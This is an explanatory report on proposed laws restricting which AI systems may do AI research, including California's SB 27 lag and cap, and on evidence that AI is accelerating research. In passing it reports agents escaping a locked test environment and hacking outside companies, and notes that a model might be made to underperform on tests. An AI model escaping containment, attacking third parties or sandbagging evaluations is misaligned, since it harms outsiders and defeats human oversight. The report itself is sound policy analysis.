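# Verifying Legal Restrictions on the AI Systems Used in AI Research

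## What does it mean to restrict the AI systems used in AI research?

AI research is the work of designing methods, writing code, running experiments, preparing data and training models to produce better AI systems. The leading AI companies now hand a growing part of this work to AI systems they built earlier. A restriction on the AI systems used in AI research would bar a developer from using a powerful new model for this work until a set time had passed, or for as long as the model's abilities exceeded a fixed level. The developer could still train the model and usually sell it. A bill introduced in California in December 2026 contains such a rule, and researchers and company executives have proposed others.

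The worry behind these proposals is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. If the loop ran fast enough, new systems could arrive faster than their developers, let alone governments, could understand or control them.

### How an idea becomes part of a model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. For example, a researcher at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, might suspect that a language model would learn faster if it were trained on easier documents first.

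Someone must first propose the idea and judge whether it deserves time on the company's machines. An AI system can suggest hundreds of ideas and help to rank them. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts. People have still kept their largest role in this step. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own work with its Claude models, reports large remaining gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

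The researcher then needs code that sorts the documents and feeds them to the model. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files and run programs for hours with little supervision, can write, test and fix this code. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase and automatically reviewing each proposed change for defects.

The team next runs a small experiment, training one small model on the old order and another on the new, and compares them. An agent can start both runs, chart the results and suggest what to try next. In April 2026 Anthropic published a case in which agents did more. People chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This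 often happens with small experiments, which is why the next step matters so much.

If the idea looks good enough, the developer uses it in a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Such runs break down, and somebody has to notice and find the cause. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it had isolated the obscure setting responsible. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, "to monitor and debug the training run" for new versions of Codex, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

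Finally, the developer tests what the finished model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. AI systems can write the test questions, grade the answers and read transcripts for signs of trouble. The results suggest new ideas, and the cycle repeats.

Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers would otherwise do. It ranges from a model suggesting a few hypotheses to a team of agents carrying out every step above. Most of the individual tasks, such as sorting files, fixing a crash or drawing a chart, are ones that programmers in any industry give the same AI systems every day. A rule about AI research has to pick out the cases in which these tasks are part of developing a new AI model.

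### Training, checkpoints and internal deployment

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Inference means running the model to produce output. It doesn't change the weights, so anyone with the weights and enough chips can run thousands of copies of the model at once, with some answering customers and others writing research code.

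Engineers measure the computation for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Some bills define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second without pausing would take about 317 years to do that much computation, and 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days. Real runs take longer because real chips fall short of their top speed.

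Developers save and test copies of a model's weights during training. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a usable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the published record of that model's testing, describes a series of such "snapshots" as well as a "helpful only" version without safeguards. So a single product name can cover many different sets of weights, and an early checkpoint can help with research while training continues on a later one.

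This also explains how a developer can use a model within its own organisation, which is called internal deployment, well before the public hears of it. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave access only to selected partners for defending software. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4. The gap between internal use and public release may widen. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant thought that companies would hold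 back their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them. The sample is small, however, and others in the study expected commercial pressure and leaks to push towards wider access.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, describes systems used only inside a company as the least transparent to outside researchers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment also affects the products the public later sees, because a company's choices about its own use of AI help determine what it can release and when. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed whenever it does privileged work such as AI research or the generation of training data, even if customers can use it too. A restriction on AI research would also need to cover publicly available models, since they can still write the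 code for their successors.

### Three things a law can limit

A law meant to slow or control AI development can restrict the models a company builds, the computing power it uses, or the AI systems that do its research.

A ban on building certain models has the most visible target, because frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. Inspectors can look for these, but a training run could still be hidden, and Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that governments could not enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply chain.

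Verifying limits on computing power is closer to an accounting problem. The usual proposal is a research compute cap, which limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to AI research. The number of chips limits the developer's total computing power, so an inspector can start from that total and ask how the developer divided it. The division may be disputed, but the amounts assigned to each use must add up to the total.

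Restrictions on the AI systems used in AI research take two main forms, which *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses alongside the compute cap. Under a deployment lag, a developer must wait a set time after a model is trained or last changed before using it for AI research. Under a capability freeze, no model above a fixed level of ability may do AI research. The lags differ greatly in length. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggests nine months. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, according to a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes and derides in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

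Such rules are the hardest of the three to check from outside, because a company can break them without changing anything an outsider can observe. Suppose a company offers a new model to customers as soon as it is trained, but must use last year's model for its research. If its engineers use the new one anyway, the company still owns the same chips, can draw the same amount of electricity and runs the same weights in the same buildings. The next model it produces doesn't show which system helped to make it. Even a small amount of forbidden use can matter, since an hour of help with a stalled training run may be worth more than a month of routine coding. A sudden jump in the company's progress might arouse suspicion, but it could have other explanations, such as a good idea from a human researcher.

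### What an inspector would have to know

Verification means gathering evidence that gives an outsider good reason to be confident that a rule is being kept. Enforcement means using powers and penalties to stop or punish a breach. Either can exist without much of the other. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets the California bill as allowing heavy daily fines long before requiring independent auditors to check companies' reports on their computing. Conversely, an outside evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping a voluntary promise but have no power to act if the company stopped.

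To verify a restriction on the AI systems used in AI research, an inspector must establish which model ran, what the developer used it for, and whether the inspector has seen all such use. In the experiment on the order of training documents, for example, the company might say that an older, permitted model wrote the code.

The inspector needs some way to tie the output to a particular set of weights, and those weights to a date or a level of ability. The model's name on a screen or in a log does not prove which model ran, because the company may hold dozens of checkpoints and variants and controls the software that labels them.

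Whether a use of AI counts as AI research depends on its purpose, which is a fact about people and projects as much as machines. Suppose an engineer asks a model why a program runs slowly. The request is ordinary maintenance if the program serves customers and AI research if the program trains the next model, yet the wording could be identical. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds a related problem in existing rules, where the blurred boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" can let systems that a company uses internally every day escape their obligations altogether.

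Completeness is probably the most demanding of the three, because the company is claiming that something did not happen anywhere. Records of permitted use cannot establish that by themselves, since even a perfect log of one group of machines leaves out what happened on the others. Anthropic draws a related distinction when it calls detectability a lower standard than verifiability. An inspector can catch a violation with one piece of good evidence, but to be confident that there were none, the inspector needs to know where all the relevant computing took place.

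Outsiders currently have little information about any of this. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use. But Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it, and that there is no standard procedure for reporting it.

### How the question reached legislatures

Recursive self-improvement was a specialist concern until 2026, when a series of disclosures by AI companies brought it to politicians' attention. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts the events. In April, Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI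 disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and 1,386 by 19 September. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They were a small minority of their companies' staff. Andrew Trask's early tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) put them at about 4% of the people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation. Anthropic's share was the highest, at nearly 10%.

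The statement's signers asked only that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a ban on automated AI research or for an immediate slowdown. They argued that the world may need the option to slow development to gain time, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist. They did not specify what those means should be. IFP, a Washington think tank that examined the statement in August 2026, called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. Restricting the models used for research would be one such policy.

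The statement was a turning point because it put senior people from rival companies behind a common request to government, and politicians soon took it up. Gottheimer, one of the members of Congress who endorsed it, did so on 4 August in *STATEMENT* (2026), which also called for mandatory rules. The original statement's influence is hard to separate from that of the July hacking incidents, which Gottheimer also cited. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) described such behaviour by AI agents as a "warning shot".

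By November, the head of a frontier developer was asking for legislation of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but its five principles for a law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, the California bill with a deployment lag, on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions, only in passing, a separate bill that would impose an outright moratorium.

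## Which restrictions have been proposed?

California's Senate Bill 27, which Senator Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would make the largest AI developers wait before using a new model for AI research. It would also limit the share of their computing power they may use for such research. Other restrictions range from Anthropic's self-imposed two-week wait to a proposed treaty that would outlaw much AI research, even when done without AI.

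### What SB 27 would forbid

The bill's deployment lag starts from the last change to a frontier model's weights. Lifland and colleagues explain that, until the lag ends, the developer may only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research. It also may not use the model's outputs to materially improve the training or architecture (the design of the network that holds the weights) of frontier models.

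In the experiment on the order of training documents, the developer could sell its new model to a bank on the first day of the lag. It could also use the model to search its own software for security holes, and measure how well the model writes research code. But it could not use the model to write the code that sorts documents for the next training run. An engineer, or an older model whose lag had ended, could still write that code.

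Without the prohibition on using the model's output, developers could exploit discoveries the model made during permitted uses. For example, developers often test whether a new model can make a training program run faster. If the model found a way to halve the running time, the test would be lawful, but the developer could not use the discovery in its next training run until the lag was over.

Permission to train the model includes permission to run it for training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer could therefore run thousands of copies of a new model during the lag without breaking the rule, and an inspector who saw them running would still have to find out what they were for.

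The lag runs from the last change to the weights, so every update restarts it. With a six-month lag, a model finished on 1 May 2027 would become available for research on 1 November. If the developer retrained it on 1 September to fix a fault, the corrected version would have to wait until 1 March 2028, though the developer could presumably keep an unchanged copy of the May version and use that from November. A model that was constantly revised would never become available, so companies would have reason to keep a fixed version for their researchers.

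Some ordinary uses are neither clearly permitted nor clearly prohibited. For example, Lifland and colleagues' list of permitted uses doesn't include a developer's lawyers or accountants using a new model in their own work, but the prohibitions that follow the list concern only research. Lifland and colleagues call the definition good but somewhat vague, and suggest it may need more detail before anyone could enforce it.

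### Which developers and models the bill covers

Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to obey the lag and the cap. To qualify, a company must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It must also have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous twelve months, counting computing and staff pay. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

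These conditions leave out nearly everyone who does AI research. A university laboratory would spend far less than the threshold. A start-up could spend $2 billion and still be exempt if all its models were below 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues add that only research spending on models above that size counts towards the $1 billion, so whether the rule covers a company would depend on how it accounts for its spending as well as on the total.

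The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers could use any model below this threshold for research on the day it was finished. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption one of the bill's two main weaknesses.

### The research compute cap and the state's later powers

SB 27 pairs the lag with a cap on research compute, under which training, experiments and running AI agents would all count as frontier AI research. Agents built on an old, permitted model would satisfy the lag, but the chips they ran on would still count towards the cap.

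A cap on the share of a developer's chips used for research doesn't limit the total number used. If the limit were 40%, a developer with 100,000 identical chips could use 40,000 of them for research. After buying another 50,000, it could use 60,000. The cap would first constrain companies that put most of their chips into research, while one with a large business serving customers might have to change little. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of a related worry about using fractional compute caps as a measure.

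From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires, could impose stronger restrictions. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) lists four kinds of order: OES could limit frontier research and development, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal deployment of new frontier models, and require developers to devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risk. OES could intervene if it found that AI was advancing at a pace that might threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. It would have to consider less burdensome options first, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's press release.

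Accounts of the bill differ on whether the lag depends on such a finding. Focal News' report of 8 December mentions delays to internal deployment only as something OES could order. Lifland and colleagues say the lag and the cap take effect automatically on 1 April, and the additional powers three months later. Their account is probably more reliable because they analyse the bill's provisions one by one, though they support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors. Focal News' report of 7 December fits their account, since it says companies would face a cap and a wait, both of which OES would review and adjust every quarter.

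If so, the numbers in the bill would only be a starting point. OES could lengthen the lag as AI systems took over more of the research, or shorten it if the danger looked smaller. Mowshowitz thinks the state's powers could extend to speed limits on AI progress and even absolute limits on capability.

Covered developers would also have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" describing what their frontier models can do and how they divide their computing power among research, risk reduction and serving customers. The reports would also include employee surveys on topics such as how much AI speeds up their work. OES would need this kind of information to decide where to set the limits, though the reports themselves would not restrict anything.

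### Blanks in the bill and its timetable

As introduced, SB 27 doesn't give the length of the lag or the percentage of the cap, which the legislature has yet to choose. These two numbers largely determine how strict the law would be. With a lag of a few days and a cap of 90%, the largest developers could carry on much as they do now, whereas a lag of a year and a cap of 20% would force them to reorganise their research. Lifland and colleagues worry that the final numbers won't be strict enough.

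The timetable is also tight. White reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, 87 days before the lag and the cap are supposed to start. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. To take effect in April, SB 27 would probably have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, would then need to sign it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker at the bill's launch, has urged Becerra to make it a priority.

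Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring SB 27, along with the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode. Mowshowitz quotes favourable reactions from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though none of them was speaking for a company. He endorses the bill, but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have worried too much that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

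### How long should the wait be?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose members wrote the analysis of SB 27, suggested a nine-month lag, about twenty times as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. Anthropic's wait applies to using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable, while safety research can begin immediately. In his November essay, Amodei presents the wait as an experiment.

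Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026. If that version had been final, a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model to the public, and a nine-month lag would have ended on 24 November.

If a company finished a better model every three months, a nine-month lag would keep its researchers about three generations behind, while a 14-day wait would let them use the newest model for most of the year. A short wait still gives the company time to check a new model for dangerous behaviour before it works on the code of its successors, but it can do little to slow a loop in which each model helps to build the next.

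Anthropic can shorten or drop its wait at any time, and the wait doesn't apply to its competitors. SB 27 would bind every covered developer to the same rule, which matters to companies that fear falling behind if they slow down alone.

### Capability freezes and public release

Under a deployment lag, the AI systems used in research keep improving, but with a delay. With a nine-month lag, researchers could use models from April 2027 in January 2028 and models from April 2028 in January 2029. A capability freeze would limit them to the same level of capability on both dates. The developer could still train and sell stronger models, but only people and the permitted systems could do the research behind them.

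The freeze would interrupt recursive self-improvement more thoroughly than a lag, because a model above the limit could never help build its successor. It would also not end on its own. Lawmakers would have to decide what should lift it, such as better methods for controlling AI systems or an international agreement, and who should judge whether that condition had been met.

Measuring ability is harder than checking a date. A regulator would have to choose tests of research skill, set a passing score, and decide how to treat a model that did well on one test and poorly on another. A model can also perform better without any change to its weights if engineers give it better tools or more time to work on a problem, so a model that scored below the threshold in January might score above it in June. This would not affect a lag based on changes to the weights.

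Another proposal would allow developers to do research only with models that they have released to the public. SB 27 does nearly the reverse, letting customers use a new model immediately while the company's own researchers must wait. Under a public-release rule, outsiders could test the systems used to build the next generation, and no company could gain a lead by keeping its best model private. Early checkpoints and internal versions without safeguards would presumably remain off limits to researchers, because the public never gets those.

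A public-release rule would slow a developer only while it held its models back. A company could avoid any wait by releasing each model as soon as training ended, perhaps with less testing. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, which it thought too good at hacking for general use. The rule would have made the company choose between releasing the model publicly and doing without it in research. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a limited release satisfy the rule, but a company might then qualify by releasing a model to a few friendly customers.

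### Moratoriums and bans

Focal News reports that California State Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill to pause the development of recursive self-improvement technology. The bill appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also reports a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence", part of a package introduced on 7 December.

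How much the moratorium would forbid depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement, which Focal News' two reports explain differently. The report of 7 December describes it as AI systems building more capable successors. Under that definition, even using a coding agent to write part of the next model's training program might be forbidden. The report of 8 December describes it as AI improving itself without human intervention. Under that narrower definition, a company whose engineers approved each step might be able to continue most of its automated research. A lag avoids some of this difficulty because it restricts particular models for a particular time, whether or not recursive self-improvement is occurring.

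Two related California bills address oversight without restricting which research tools companies use. AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing law on frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it would place embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with access close to an employee's) inside developers and add recursive self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks. A second bill from McNerney would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. Either bill could provide inspectors to check compliance with a restriction like the one in SB 27.

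A federal bill unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, from the same month, also proposes an outright ban. Such a ban limits what a company may build, but by itself it wouldn't prevent the company from using today's models to do research on anything short of superintelligence. A developer could therefore automate its laboratory completely and stay within the law until the result became too capable.

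Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A developer under such a limit could use any AI systems for research, as long as its own models did not improve too quickly. The regulator could then focus on testing finished models and wouldn't need to know which system had written which code. But it would learn of a breach only after a model had improved too much, and a company might hide a strong model or make it perform badly on the tests. As of 4 December 2026, the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

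### Banning the research itself

All these proposals would allow human researchers to look for better ways of training AI, at least until the resulting AI became too capable or progress too fast. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, would go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out their draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit how many FLOP a training run could use and prohibit dangerous AI research, whether humans or AI systems carry it out.

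Under the draft, research counts as dangerous if it brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training a large model on many small, scattered groups of chips would make verification harder, because inspectors look for large concentrations of chips. People could keep using current AI applications that the parties considered safe.

Human research is covered because a limit on the size of training runs weakens as methods improve. If researchers discover how to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, a run below the limit can produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. SB 27's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has the same weakness, and nothing in the bill stops people from finding such improvements.

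Under the treaty, the experiment on the order of training documents could be illegal even if a person did all of it by hand. Inspectors would have to detect forbidden ideas rather than establish which model had written the code, and some of those ideas can be pursued with little more than a few chips and a notebook. The prohibition would also apply to universities and published science, where SB 27 would not restrict researchers.

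Lifland and colleagues see the treaty and the bill as complementary. They count the treaty among the plans for a durable slowdown and hope SB 27 could provide time to put such a plan in place.

The table shows how the main proposals stood on 9 December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | To whom it would apply | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27, deployment lag | Using a frontier model, or its output, for frontier AI research until a set time after its weights last changed | Developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP and over $1 billion a year in frontier research spending | Introduced in California on 7 December; length blank; planned start 1 April 2027 |
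| SB 27, research compute cap | Spending more than a set share of computing power on frontier AI research | The same developers | Same bill; percentage blank; planned start 1 April 2027 |
| SB 27, state powers | Whatever OES limits by order, including automated AI research and internal deployment | Frontier developers | Same bill; powers would start in July 2027 |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Using a new model for AI research for nine months | US frontier developers | Policy proposal, August 2026 |
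| Anthropic's wait | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days | Anthropic only | Voluntary experiment, announced 30 November |
| Capability freeze | Using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research | Depends on the version | Policy idea |
| Public-release rule | Using unreleased models for AI research | Depends on the version | Policy idea |
| SB 11 | Developing recursive self-improvement technology, temporarily | AI developers in California | Introduced on 7 December |
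| Sanders bill | Artificial superintelligence, permanently | The AI industry across the United States | Unveiled on 23 September |
| SAFE AI Act | Capability growth faster than a limit the government may set | Frontier developers across the United States | Discussion draft |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Everyone in the countries that join | Research proposal, November 2025 |

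## How much AI research do AI systems already do, and what danger does that show?

Restricting the AI systems used in AI research would be pointless if they contributed little to it, and hard to justify if their contribution did no harm. There is now good evidence that they contribute a lot, but weaker evidence that this does harm. Most of the evidence of their contribution comes from Anthropic, which controlled what outsiders could publish about its work.

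### Writing more code is different from making faster progress

AI companies often report what share of their code AI systems write. That share can be a poor measure of how much faster the models are improving, which would be more useful for a legislator to know.

Suppose an engineer spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. An AI system takes over all the coding and does it eight times as fast. The same work now takes 22.5 hours, so the engineer can do about 1.8 times as much in a week, even though AI writes every line. Even instant coding could only double the engineer's output, because the other work would still take 20 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

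Research also needs chips to run experiments on. A simple economic model treats people's work and computing power as equally important and multiplies their square roots together. In that model, if a company does 1.8 times as much work with the same computing power, its methods improve only about 1.3 times as fast. If half of the company's progress comes from better methods and half from ever larger training runs, its models improve about 17% faster. These numbers are illustrative, and researchers disagree about how much computing power limits research.

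The share of code written by AI can also rise without saving any time, if engineers spend as long checking it as they once spent writing their own. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026). In a later trial, returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the later trial probably understated the benefit, because it may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

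Today's agents are much stronger than the tools in either trial, so these results are a poor guide to the speedup in late 2026. They still show that programmers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable, and much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of such estimates.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure is, if anything, conservative, because some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

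Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't measure the code's value. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes probably didn't save four years of staff time.

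In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked technical workers separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One explanation is that people use AI most on low-value tasks. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trials, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In May, METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

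Another approach is to work backwards from the code. A model that METR (2026) published in July assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and everything else, and shift it towards whatever has become more productive. Let β be the share of time they originally spent coding, g the speedup in coding, and σ a measure of how easily coding can replace other work, for example by running another experiment instead of thinking for longer. The overall speedup U and the increase in code M are then:

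U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8 when σ is close to 1, and it changes little if σ is 0.5 (2.7) or 2 (2.9). So an eightfold increase in code would make researchers nearly three times as productive, provided that the extra code was as useful as the old. The result depends mostly on that condition. Kwa, the METR researcher who made the estimate, notes that colleagues disagree with it. A commenter on Kwa's post also pointed out that if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, the researchers could not even have doubled their useful code. Chan and colleagues have proposed tracking how researchers spend their time, which would replace one of the model's assumptions with a measurement.

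Anthropic has also tested Claude directly on research tasks. It asks each new model to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speedups in real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. In the April experiment on AI safety, the task was to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

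Claude does less well at deciding what to try. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had its suggestions judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

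### Are the models improving faster?

The fullest evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and that its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

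METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

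The tests mostly contain tasks with clear answers. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If these figures are right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

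Anthropic's voluntary safety policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet made it twice as fast. But a private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

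Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of growth in AI ability. If better methods used to supply half of that growth and larger training runs the other half, methods would have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that people's work and computing for experiments are equally important, so researchers' work must speed up by the square of these figures, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to perhaps ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

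Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The match between this figure and the calculation is weaker support than it looks, because such reports have been wrong before and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people's work and computing count equally. If people's work counted for more, a much smaller speedup would be enough.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

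Evidence of faster progress at a second company appeared on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured all its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

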